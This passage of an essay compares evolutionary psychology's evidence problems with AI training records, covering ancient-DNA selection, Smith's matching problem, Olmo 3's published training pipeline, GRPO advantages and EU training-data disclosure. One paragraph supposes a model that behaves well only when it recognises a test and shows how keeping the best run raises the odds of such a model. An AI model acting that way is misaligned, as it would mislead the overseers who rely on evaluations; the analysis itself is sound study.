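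The typical strength of selection was 0.86%, meaning roughly that copies of the favored allele multiplied 0.86% faster per generation than copies of its rival. At that rate, an allele would go from 1% of the population's gene copies to about 16% in ten thousand years, or about 345 generations. An eyewitness could hardly have noticed a 0.86% difference. If people averaged two surviving children, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the eyewitness would have to count the children of about 120,000 people of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Ancient DNA therefore supplies one of the items on Lewontin's list better than a visit to the past would.

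Hagen expected little change mainly because, like Tooby and Cosmides, he thought 500 generations were too few for a complex new adaptation to evolve. The study does not refute this, since a shift in the frequency of existing alleles is not such an adaptation. But he also wrote that very little had changed physiologically, which is now hard to defend for West Eurasia, where selection altered skin color, blood groups and many immune genes. Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, considers the results strongly in line with earlier research.

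### An allele does not identify its cause

Geneticists cannot tell from DNA alone why an allele spread. A mutation called CCR5-Δ32 makes people with two copies completely resistant to HIV, but HIV is far too recent to explain why the mutation first became common. Researchers once dated its rise to the Middle Ages and credited the Black Death. Later work moved the date back to more than 5,000 years ago and found no significant sign of selection. Akbari and colleagues now find that selection did favor the mutation, which rose from about 2% to 8% of gene copies between about 6,000 and 2,000 years ago. This is too early for the Black Death, but the plague bacterium was already present in the region by then, so plague is again a possible cause, along with other pathogens.

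Selection can also reverse direction. An allele of the gene TYK2 that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies rose from about 0% to 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. The researchers suggest that this happened because different diseases were common at different times. No one could tell from the modern frequency alone that selection first favored the allele and then opposed it.

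Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* gives several reasons to be cautious about inferring why an allele spread. The allele may affect several traits, only one of which selection favored. It may have spread because it sits next to the gene that mattered. Or modern databases may not include its important effect.

These problems are worst for mental traits. Akbari and colleagues added up the effects of many alleles and found that the combinations that now predict higher intelligence test scores had increased by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, while those that predict schizophrenia had decreased by the same amount. Alleles associated with more years of schooling also became more common, mostly before most people had schools to attend. To find what selection had acted on, the researchers split the schooling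 result into cognitive and non-cognitive parts, but both had increased and the difference between them was not significant. They found no selection on the alleles that predict brain volume.

Many alleles associated with more schooling are also associated with a lower risk of diabetes-related traits. Selection may therefore have acted on metabolism, with the change in predicted test scores as a side effect. The Broad Institute's account rejects the conclusion that Europeans evolved to be smarter. We have heritable variation and a measured advantage here, but we still don't know what the advantage was.

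### Why did human intelligence evolve?

Researchers have proposed several explanations of human intelligence, but the surviving evidence does little to settle which is right. Potts argues that a changeable climate favored minds that could cope with many conditions. The philosopher Kim Sterelny likewise argues, in a book that Browne reviews, that the mind is adapted to the range of ancestral environments rather than their average. The "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis attributes intelligence to social competition, in which better cheats selected for better detectors of cheating, who in turn selected for better cheats. Another possible explanation is that cleverer people were better at finding and getting food.

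| Explanation | What we would expect to find | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Climate swings | Brains grew fastest in unstable periods and places | Skulls are few, and a change of climate also alters food and social life |
| Social competition | Brains grew as groups became larger and more competitive | Group size is hard to infer from a campsite, and deception leaves no remains |
| Foraging | Brains grew as people took up foods that were harder to obtain | New foods and tools may be a result of larger brains |

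Suppose brains grew fastest during an unstable period, and that this was 60% likely if climate was the main cause and 40% likely if social competition was. The finding multiplies the odds in favor of climate by only 1.5. The same pattern in ten unrelated lineages would multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which is why the comparative method works well when there are enough species. Human evolution provides one such case, or perhaps a few if Neanderthals evolved some of their brain size separately.

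More than one of these explanations may also be partly true. Sterelny thinks the main error has been to focus on competition and neglect cooperation, which he believes expanded greatly at least half a million years ago. But hard times could have made cooperation more valuable, cooperation could have made new foods available, and each could have created new chances to cheat. To work out how much each factor contributed, we would need to know how much it affected reproduction in each generation.

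### Unknown so far, and lost for good

Some of the gaps will probably close. More ancient genomes would reveal more selected alleles, and Akbari and colleagues calculate that genomes from people who lived more than 8,000 years ago would add the most. According to the Broad Institute, Reich wants to look for similar patterns in East Asia, East Africa and the Americas. If the same allele rose in places that shared a disease but not a diet, that would help identify the selection pressure. Laboratory experiments can establish what an allele does in living cells, and neuroscientists may one day determine whether cheater detection is a single mechanism. Better-dated skulls and lake sediments would allow a more precise test of the climate hypothesis.

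Other evidence is almost certainly gone. Reich considers the period between one and two million years ago the most important in human evolution, but does not expect to study it with ancient DNA. Even a complete genome from that time would not show what the person it came from said, whom she trusted or why her children survived. Buller thinks the evidence we would need to explain our distinctive mental traits is lost "probably forever".

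Lewontin wrote that form and even behavior may leave fossil remains but that "forces like natural selection do not". This was too pessimistic about the last ten thousand years, for which geneticists can now measure the strength of selection using DNA from old bones. His remark still applies to the causes of selection on the early human mind. For example, we cannot infer how common infidelity was from skeletons and stone axes.

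## What a complete ancestral record would still not show

Suppose we had a film of the whole Pleistocene, covering every place where our ancestors lived, along with a family tree and everyone's genome. We could count how often women were unfaithful, see how hunters divided their meat and find out how many children each person raised. We could also see whether our ancestors escaped predators by hiding in bushes or by running, a question that the philosopher Subrena Smith, a critic of evolutionary psychology, asks in an interview quoted on downes.ca. But the film would not record anyone's thoughts, and several objections to evolutionary psychology have little to do with gaps in the evidence.

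### One problem or many?

A woman is digging up roots with her child beside her when a leopard approaches. She notices it, picks up the child and climbs a tree. We could say she has solved one adaptive problem, avoiding predators, or four: noticing the leopard, judging its distance, choosing an escape route and protecting a child. We could also call the whole episode a small part of a single problem, leaving descendants. Philosophers call this ambiguity the grain problem. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a Non-evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, cite Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths for it.

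The number of problems matters because evolutionary psychologists expect a separate mental mechanism for each one. Tooby and Cosmides put the number of mechanisms in the hundreds or thousands. They argue that a woman who used her taste in food to choose a mate would choose a very strange mate.

Buller replies in *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique* that two problems can need different solutions without needing different mechanisms. A girl might learn to pick plump, juicy peaches by copying her parents, and later learn to choose a mate by copying the way older women choose men. She would use different criteria for peaches and men, but she would have learned both sets through the same mechanism, learning from others.

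The film would be little help in deciding whether to count predators as one condition or several. The formula given earlier for comparing two heritable variants adds up one variant's advantage over the other across all the conditions that ancestors met. If predators contribute 0.05 offspring to that total, we can enter them as one condition or as leopards (0.03) and snakes (0.02), and the total is the same. So even someone who knew every number in the formula could not use it to choose between the two descriptions. The film might show that people who ran from snakes as they ran from leopards tended to die, which would be evidence that the two dangers called for different responses, but one mechanism can produce both responses.

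Evolutionary psychologists do have a way to choose a grain. Biologists had already divided survival and reproduction into topics with their own theories, such as how much parents should invest in their young and when unrelated animals should cooperate. Cosmides and Tooby assumed that the mind has a mechanism for each topic. Nettle and Scott-Phillips call this a gambit, because natural selection may not have divided the mind the way biologists divided their subject. Researchers can revise the assumption if it yields no new predictions. This is a sensible way to begin, but only evidence from living minds could vindicate it. For example, if an injury destroyed people's ability to detect cheats but left the rest of their reasoning intact, we would have some reason to count cheater detection as a separate mechanism.

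### Selection of and selection for

A record of survivors can easily obscure the difference between selection *of* and selection *for*, which the philosopher Elliott Sober explained with a child's toy. The toy is a closed tube divided by several discs, each with smaller holes than the one above. A child puts balls of various sizes in at the top and shakes the tube, and only the smallest reach the bottom. Balls of the same size also have the same color, and the smallest are green. Sober says that there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because a ball's size determines whether it gets through a hole.

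*The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* (Maung, 2024) adopts Sober's definition, on which a trait is an adaptation for a task only if it spread because it performed that task. Greenness would fail this test even though every ball at the bottom is green. A beating heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but animals with working hearts survived because of the pumping.

With the toy, we can settle the matter by painting a small ball red and shaking again. We can't alter the people in a film, but some of them may have one trait without the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who remember faces well are usually also good at detecting cheats. People with both abilities raise 2.4 children on average, and people with neither raise 2.0. Either ability could explain the difference. If people with only the memory for faces also average 2.4, and people who are only good at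 detecting cheats average 2.0, memory is the better explanation. A film of nearly two million years would contain a great many people with just one of the abilities, so it would shrink the problem considerably. But it would contain none if the same genes gave everyone both abilities or neither.

Gould and Lewontin made a related argument in 1979 with an example from architecture. The central dome of St Mark's Basilica in Venice rests on four round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. Any dome set on four round arches leaves four such spaces, whether or not anyone wants them. At St Mark's, each spandrel holds a mosaic that fits it so well that a visitor might think the architect created the space for the mosaic. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often made the same mistake when they found a use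 for a trait and concluded that selection had produced the trait for that use.

A film of the building work would show that the spaces came before the mosaics. To understand that the spaces were unavoidable, we would also need some geometry. For a mental trait, the equivalent of geometry is knowing how brains develop, especially which features a growing brain can't have without also having others. Film of children growing up, along with their genomes, would provide some of this knowledge, and experiments on development would provide more.

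Gould and Lewontin also complained that biologists never let an adaptive explanation fail for lack of evidence. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse told Aftab, in *Why Did Evolution Leave Us Vulnerable to Mental Disorders?*, that their article set back the study of adaptation and behavior by a decade. But he also finds the mistake they described very hard to correct. He warns his students against wild adaptive explanations at the start of each semester, and at the end they hand in papers with titles such as "The selective advantages of anorexia nervosa".

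The complaint that hypotheses in evolutionary psychology cannot be tested is now out of date. *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2026) describes three hypotheses that evolutionary psychologists proposed and later evidence refuted. One tried to explain male homosexuality by the help that gay men might give to their relatives. Researchers refuted all three without observing the ancestral past. But refuting one adaptive explanation leaves open whether the trait is an adaptation for something else or a spandrel.

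### Building on what was already there

Buller argues in Scientific American that even if we could identify precisely every problem our ancestors faced, we still couldn't infer much about the mechanisms that solved them, because selection works by keeping modifications to existing traits. The mechanism that evolves therefore depends on which traits already existed and how they could change.

Buller's example is human mating. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss regards lasting partnerships and brief affairs as parts of one strategy, in which the mind unconsciously weighs the reproductive advantages and disadvantages of an affair. Buller argues that our lineage probably began with a form of lust that promoted promiscuity, because chimpanzees and bonobos are highly promiscuous. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp traces lust back further, to before the first mammals. The emotions that bond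 couples evolved later. If Buller is right, a married person tempted by an affair has two conflicting urges that evolved at very different times, rather than making a single calculation with a close result.

A film of the Pleistocene would start much too late to settle this. A longer film would show when couples began to stay together and whether the pattern of affairs changed at the same time. Any film would start with animals that already had some design, unless it went back to the origin of life. This is less of a problem for specific questions. For mating, we could probably start with the last ancestor we share with chimpanzees.

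So a longer film would shrink the problem but not eliminate it. To understand why selection produced this mind and not another, we would have to know what the ancestral brain could have become. The genomes that come with the film contain only the mutations that occurred, not all those that could have.

### From the problem to the solution

Rellihan (2012) goes further and disputes the inference from an ancestral problem to a present mechanism. Evolutionary psychologists usually justify this inference with the modest claim that the mind is too complex and too useful to have arisen without selection. Rellihan objects that we could be certain of this and still have no idea which mechanisms selection had produced. To predict the mechanism, we would have to assume that the selection pressures on a population determine how it evolves.

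According to Rellihan, that assumption holds only if heritable variations are small, unbiased in direction and plentiful. If a single mutation can make a large difference, a population may jump to a distant solution instead of improving the nearest one. If mutations tend to change a trait in one direction, they help steer evolution. And if useful variants are rare, the outcome may depend on which one happens to arise first.

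Russell Lande's equation for evolutionary change, mentioned earlier, makes the role of variation explicit:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the change in each trait's average over one generation, β is the strength of selection on each trait, and G is a table of how much heritable variation each trait has and how far the traits vary together. Suppose there are two traits, selection favors higher values of trait 1 with a strength of 1, and trait 2 does not affect reproduction. In suitable units, three invented populations under this same selection would change as follows.

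| Heritable variation | Change in trait 1 | Change in trait 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both traits vary (0.5 each), independently | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both traits vary (0.5 each), mostly together (0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Only trait 2 varies | 0 | 0 |

In the second population, trait 2 increases almost as fast as trait 1, although it is useless, like the color of the balls in Sober's example. In the third, neither trait changes. Someone who knew only the selection pressures would predict the same result for all three populations.

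Even within one species, a problem may have several solutions. Females of the marine crustacean *Paracerceis sculpta* live in groups inside sponges, and Buller describes three types of male that gain access to them in different ways. Large males guard the females. Medium-sized males resemble females and imitate their courtship display, so the large males let them in. Small males sneak past when the large males are inattentive. The three types are equally successful at reproducing, and the difference between them is genetic. A perfect description of the sponges and the females would probably not have led anyone to predict all three.

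How much this counts against evolutionary psychologists depends on what they use the inference for. Downes (2015), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design*, thinks their position is closest to "explanatory adaptationism", the view that the apparent design of living things is the great question of biology and natural selection is the answer. Somebody can believe this without thinking that selection controls every outcome. Nettle and Scott-Phillips describe efficient design as a starting assumption that experiments can then test. Rellihan's argument has little force against researchers who use an ancestral problem to decide which experiment to run, but much more against those who offer the problem as evidence that the mechanism exists.

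With the film and its genomes, we could estimate G in each generation and explain many changes after they had happened, but inference from the problem alone would be no more reliable than before.

### Smith's matching problem

Smith (2019), in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, concludes that evolutionary psychology in its present form is impossible. She argues that anyone who explains a present mental mechanism by its ancestral function has to establish three things:

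1. Our ancestors had a mechanism that corresponds to the present one.
2. The present mechanism descends from the ancestral one, and has the same function for that reason.
3. Selection favored the ancestral mechanism because it performed that function.

Smith calls this the matching problem. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (2020), a summary of her argument published by ProSocial World, she explains that resemblance would not be enough, because people in every generation may develop similar mechanisms from similar experiences without inheriting the mechanisms. For example, literate people have a region of the cortex associated with reading, the visual word form area. Maung points out that writing is less than six thousand years old, which is probably too short a time for selection to have produced such a region. The region acquires its role when a person learns to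 read.

Smith also asks what would make an ancestral behavior and a present one the same kind of behavior. If we classify them by their effects, we may group together behaviors that have different mental causes. If we classify them by their evolved functions, we assume what we set out to prove. If we classify them by the mechanisms that produce them, our argument is circular, since psychologists identify those mechanisms by the behavior.

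Hagen's reply to Smith, ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible?*, argues from one of her own examples. Smith accepts that the blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because birds and all groups of mammals have it, even though nobody has observed an ancestral human blinking. Hagen argues that if comparison with other species is good enough for blinking, it is also good enough for spatial memory, disease avoidance and maternal care. He agrees with Buller that such comparisons don't work for language. Rare mutations in the FOXP2 gene disrupt language, and DNA that regulates it changed unusually fast in the human lineage, but he calls this evidence suggestive at best.

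Hagen also thinks that Smith misunderstands how scientists choose between hypotheses. They look for the best available explanation and don't need direct evidence for everything it implies. The biologist Jerry Coyne agrees in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), although he considers much of evolutionary psychology untestable storytelling. He suggests that by Smith's standard we couldn't trust any family tree of species without fossils of all the common ancestors.

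Other work supports Hagen on descent. In *Psychological Categories as Homologies*, Ereshefsky (2007) says that ethologists, who study animal behavior, have well-developed methods for testing whether species inherited a behavior from a common ancestor, and he recommends that psychologists adopt them. *Evo Devo meets the mind* argues that common descent is easier to establish than adaptive function. If so, Smith's second condition may often be easier to meet than her third.

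These replies defeat the claim that evolutionary psychology is impossible, but they don't support all of it. Maung, who applies Smith's argument to psychiatry, observes that traits we share with other animals are often too general to explain what interests us. Inflammation, which our vertebrate ancestors had long before humans existed, plays a part in some depression. But an evolutionary explanation of inflammation doesn't explain depression, which also involves guilt and shame.

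The film would make the matching problem much smaller. We would see that nobody in the Pleistocene could read. We could also make progress on depression, for which Maung describes three rival explanations: it is a breakdown of a useful mechanism, it was once useful but no longer is, or it is still useful. If the film showed that ancestors who lost energy and hope after a setback gave up doomed projects and raised more children, the breakdown explanation would look much less likely.

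Even with a complete film of ancestral life, we could not see which mechanism produced a behavior. Buss holds that men evolved to be more sensitive to a partner's sexual infidelity, and women to a partner's emotional attachment to someone else. Buller proposes that both sexes have the same capacity for jealousy and react to whatever they believe threatens the relationship. He points out that only about a quarter of German men find sexual infidelity more upsetting than emotional infidelity, and that gay men are even less likely to do so than heterosexual women. Buss would expect a man in the film to fly into a rage over his wife's affair, and so would Buller if the man believed the affair might end the marriage. To decide between them, we would have to change the man's beliefs and see whether his jealousy changed too, or examine his brain in far more detail than anyone can at present.

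### Problems that could arise in any shaped system

Some of these difficulties would remain however good the record was. They could therefore arise for anything that selection or training has shaped, including an AI system:

- We can describe the same history as one task or as many, and the system may have a single general ability where we expect several special ones, or the reverse.
- A trait can spread because it accompanies a useful one. In AI training, too, a trait can spread without earning any reward.
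- The same pressures can have different effects on systems that started out different.
- A problem may have several solutions. Which one a system reaches depends on the variants that arise or, in a neural network, partly on its inductive bias.
- Different mechanisms can produce the same behavior in every situation on record and then diverge in a new one.

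## What an AI training record contains

A developer can record how an AI model is made while it happens, which nobody could do for human evolution in the Pleistocene. Most companies keep these records private, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, publishes them for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 billion or 32 billion weights, for which Ai2 released "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency". Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial models, but their developers probably go through broadly similar stages.

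The amounts below are for Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | What the network learned from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, scientific papers, code | 5.93 trillion tokens, chosen from 9.31 trillion |
| Midtraining | Better web pages, plus math, code and questions with answers | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context training | Long documents mixed with midtraining text | 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size |
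| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked answers to imitate | About 2.3 million examples |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks that a program or another model scores | 104,869 tasks |

### From the web to a training text

Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its programs removed spam, adult sites, pages not in English, and pages that were too short or repetitive, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A log can store where each document came from and which filter, if any, removed it.

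Ai2 then scored the remaining pages for quality, using a classifier trained on examples of good text that included conversations between people and chatbots. It removed low-scoring pages and included the best ones up to seven times. To decide how much of each topic to include, Ai2 trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used their test scores to predict the best mixture. Science and programming make up a much larger share of the final mixture than of the web. Someone who knew everything on the web but not these choices would therefore have a poor idea of what was in Olmo 3's training data.

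### Order, settings and snapshots

The record should also include the order of the data, since each update builds on the last. For the first Olmo model, *OLMo* (2024) describes tools that reproduce this order and look up which data the network was trained on at each step. Ai2 also released more than 500 checkpoints, one for every thousand updates. The data mixtures released with Olmo 3 are reconstructions of what the training program sampled. According to Ettinger and colleagues, these mixtures contain all the tokens the network was trained on.

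Developers also log the code and settings, which they sometimes change during training. One important setting, the learning rate, controls how far each update moves the weights. Ai2 planned the smaller model's learning rate for a run of 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half of the schedule to cover 5.93 trillion. It stopped pretraining the larger model early, at 5.5 trillion.

The ideal record would include a checkpoint after every update, but it would be enormous. The larger model learned from about 8 million tokens per update, so its pretraining took nearly 700,000 updates. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint would take up 64 gigabytes, and the full set would take up about 44 million gigabytes. If a developer instead saves every thousandth version, the model trains on 8 billion tokens between checkpoints. To see what happened in between, someone has to rerun that stretch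 of training exactly.

A model's weights may also come from more than one training run. Ai2 put the larger model through midtraining twice, with different seeds, and averaged the two sets of weights. The averaged model scored 2.9 points higher in math than the model from one run and 1.6 points higher than the model from the other. A complete history of this model therefore has to include both runs.

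### Attempts and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the network helps produce its own training data, so a developer has to save its rollouts as well as the tasks. Ai2 first had the 7-billion-weight model try each task eight times, and removed the tasks it solved more than five times. The remaining tasks used several kinds of reward. In math, a program gave 1 for an answer that matched the reference answer and 0 for any other. For open-ended conversation, another developer's model, Qwen3 32B, gave a score between 0 and 1.

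A single rollout and its reward are not enough to work out what the network learned from them. Ai2 used a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that rewards each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average reward for the group, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If one attempt out of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, Aᵢ is 0.75 for the successful attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. If all four succeed, Aᵢ is 0 for every attempt, and Ai2's program discards the group. Because a reward of 1 can have a large effect or none, depending on the other rewards, the log has to include the whole group.

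Olmo 3's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and Ai2 saved time by updating the weights while rollouts were still in progress. One version of the network could begin an answer and a later version could finish it, so a complete log would have to include which version produced each token.

### What a careful log leaves out

Many developers pay raters to compare pairs of answers and log which answer each rater preferred. If the preferred answer was more accurate but also longer and more flattering, the rater may have chosen it for any of these qualities. The developer could ask for reasons, but people do not always know why they chose something.

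Ai2 made the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think without raters. It had a large Qwen model and a much smaller one answer each question, and always labeled the large model's answer as the better one. This avoids the problem of raters' hidden reasons but makes the record more dependent on models whose training data are not public.

Much of Olmo 3's other training text also came from models. Sources that Ettinger and colleagues mark as synthetic supplied about 58% of the midtraining tokens, and other models wrote or rewrote most of those sources. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the worked answers for supervised fine-tuning. We can read every word these two models contributed without knowing what shaped the models themselves, and some of their traits may have passed to Olmo 3 through the text. Ai2 filtered out both answers that mentioned other AI developers and reasoning that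 reflected Chinese political values, presumably because it had found some, but these filters would not have removed traits that nobody thought to look for.

A log of the final run also leaves out the runs that came before it. Ai2 tested 25 sources of math text in 80 short training runs and kept five of the sources. It tried five full versions of the midtraining mixture, and its report covers three. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), exploratory work accounts for 82% of a training effort in some cases. An abandoned run affects the final weights indirectly, because its results influence which data and settings the developers use next.

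Developers also choose which version to keep. For supervised fine-tuning of the larger model, Ai2 tried four learning rates and compared the resulting models on standard tests. Staff then asked the candidates a set of "vibe-test" questions to get an impression of how they behaved. They kept a weighted average of two checkpoints. Test scores are easy to log, but the training record includes staff impressions only if someone writes them down.

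Keeping only the best of several training runs could greatly affect what we should conclude about a model's motives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four independent runs has a 20% chance of producing a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, and that such a model always gets the best results. If the developers keep the best of the four, they have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of keeping such a model. Someone who had only the log of the winning run would put the chance at 20%. Real candidates often share the same pretraining, so their flaws are less independent than this, and no test is so reliably misleading. But someone with only the winning run's log would still underestimate the chance whenever the tests favored the flaw.

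Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that documentation makes such decisions look tidier than they were, because people build datasets by trial and error and then describe the process as a clean series of steps. Ettinger and colleagues are franker, and give a reason that nobody could have learned from the data. They reused the smaller model's mixture of reinforcement learning tasks for the larger one because they were short of time and computing power.

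### Who can read the record

A developer with the full log is in the best position to infer a model's motives from its history. Its staff can look up abandoned runs and ask colleagues why one checkpoint seemed better than another. They can't look up the history of another company's model.

An outsider studying an open model has whatever the developer published, which may be a great deal. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses a version of Olmo 3 from before post-training and one from after each post-training stage. With such a series, a researcher can find the stage at which a behavior first appeared. Ai2 quotes Yuan He, formerly of the University of Oxford, as saying that Olmo's openness made possible a study of how the frequency of names and things in pretraining text affects the way a model handles facts.

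Outsiders studying a closed model can question it and read what the company discloses, but they have to reconstruct the training data from traces, much as a paleontologist reconstructs a habitat from teeth and pollen. One useful trace is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Most language models use a kind called byte-pair encoding. To build one, a developer takes a sample of text and splits it into single bytes, which are roughly letters. A program then finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often, merges it into a new token, and repeats this many times. The merges are listed in order, and a pair's place on the list depends on how common it was in the sample.

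Hayase and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked backward from such lists to the samples behind them. An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose a sample contains only English prose and computer code, and that α is the share of prose. The pair "th" occurs 30 times per thousand characters in prose and twice in code, while a double space occurs 5 times in prose and 40 times in code. If the program merged the double space first, then

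5α + 40(1 − α) > 30α + 2(1 − α)

so α is less than about 0.60. Every later merge supplies further inequalities, and together they can leave only a narrow range.

When Hayase and colleagues tested their method on tokenizers with known samples, it recovered the proportions with high precision. They then inferred that 39% of the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that the samples for GPT-3.5 and Claude were about 60% code.

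These are findings about tokenizers, however, and a developer can build a tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another. Ai2, for example, derived Olmo 3's tokenizer from cl100k, which OpenAI used for GPT-3.5. Code repositories supplied about 7% of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, but an outsider who had only the tokenizer might conclude that the model learned mostly from code. A paleontologist can make a similar mistake with a bone that a river carried in from somewhere else.

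### What companies have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for this, intended as a "common minimal baseline". Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain that the six-page form has three parts, in which a provider identifies itself and its model, lists its data sources, and describes how it respected limits on data mining and removed illegal content. According to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a completed summary gives the amount of text, images, audio or video only as a broad range, along with the date when data collection ended and a yes or no for each type of source.

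Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries in January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that continues their work, now lists 80, as well as 46 other models that seem to need a summary but for which the researchers found none. Its grades run from A+ to F. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, has an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 both have a C and a D+.

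Even an A+ summary would help little in inferring a model's motives. The EU designed the summaries mainly for people, such as copyright holders, who want to know whether a company used their work. The form does not cover the order of the data, the rollouts or the rewards. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also requires a high-level summary. Orr reports that OpenAI's response lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labelers, which would probably describe most of its competitors' data too.

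Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations of models. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Martino Lena objects that companies still don't have to disclose their judgment calls as such, including when to stop testing. But a regulator can at least demand any record a company has kept.

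### What "fully logged" will mean

From here on, a "fully logged" model is a hypothetical one whose training record has no gaps. The record contains every document in the order used in training, along with the filters, code, settings and seeds. It includes a checkpoint after every update and every rollout with its reward. It also includes the same material for abandoned runs, and the test results the developers used to choose between versions.

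A fully logged model's training record contains the raters' choices but not their reasons, and any text that other models supplied but not the history of those models. No real model is fully logged in this sense, although Olmo 3 comes fairly close. Any remaining uncertainty about a fully logged model's goals is not due to a failure to save data.

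## Which training examples actually shape a model

A fully logged model's record could contain trillions of tokens and millions of rewards, many of which made almost no difference to the finished model. Many ancestral conditions likewise had little effect on evolution, so evolutionary psychologists define the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) by weighting each condition by its effect on reproduction as well as its frequency. A rare flood can therefore count for more than a constant nuisance. The equivalent for AI is the effective training distribution, which weights each training example by how much it changed the model rather than how often it occurred.

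Nobody can look up how often our ancestors encountered a situation or how it shaped them. With a full training record, we can count how often each example occurred. Since the record has a checkpoint after every update, we can also work out what each update did.

### Why a familiar sentence counts for little

Gradient descent changes the weights after each batch of examples, using an average:

Δθ = η × (1/B) × Σ gᵢ

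Here Δθ is the change in the weights, B is the number of examples in the batch and η is the learning rate. The gradient gᵢ is the direction to move the weights to make example i more probable, and it is longer when a small step in that direction would help more.

A network learns little from an example it already predicts well. To predict the next token, it gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right token has probability p, the update pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p. When the network gives "Paris" a probability of 30% after "The capital of France is", the push is 0.7. Once the probability has reached 99%, the push is 0.01, so seventy more encounters with the sentence would together push the score no harder than the single encounter at 30% did.

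A hard push can still have a small effect. Web pages contain many telephone numbers, which a network usually can't predict. If it gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%, the push toward the correct one is always 0.9. But one page pushes toward a 3 and the next toward a 7, so over many pages most of these pushes cancel out.

What matters for a particular trait is whether an example pushes the weights in a direction that affects it. If T is the average level of the trait, then for a small update

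ΔT ≈ (η/B) × Σ ∇T · gᵢ

where ∇T is the direction that would raise the trait fastest. The product ∇T · gᵢ is positive if the example pushes the weights that way, negative if it pushes them back, and zero if it pushes them at right angles. A page of French poetry might count for a lot in how well a model spells French and for nothing in how it treats a user's requests. A model therefore has a different effective training distribution for each trait, much as each adaptation has its own EEA.

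Most training programs rescale each batch's average gradient or cap its length, so how much an example counts depends partly on the other examples in its batch.

### Eight attempts at one task

In reinforcement learning, an example can count for exactly nothing. To calculate an attempt's advantage, GRPO usually takes the difference between its reward and the group's average, then divides by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

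Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Ai2's variant for Olmo 3, described earlier, left out the division by σ. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure.

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts at a task earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model, however often the task appears in the log. Some developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This penalty still affects the model, but its effect doesn't depend on the rewards.

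If the model solves the task with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% when p is 50%, but only 8% when p is 1% or 99%. A hard task may therefore have no effect on the model for most of a run, a large effect while the model is learning to solve it, and almost none afterward. Counting how often the task appears in the log would not reveal these changes.

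### The model produces its own examples

Developers choose the text for pretraining, and the network's mistakes affect only how much each passage changes the network. In reinforcement learning, the model's behavior also determines what the examples are. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of training, and *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on balance it uses more computing power than pretraining. For example, the developers of the model Beam pretrained it for less than four weeks on 6,144 chips, then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 chips and more than 100 million rollouts.

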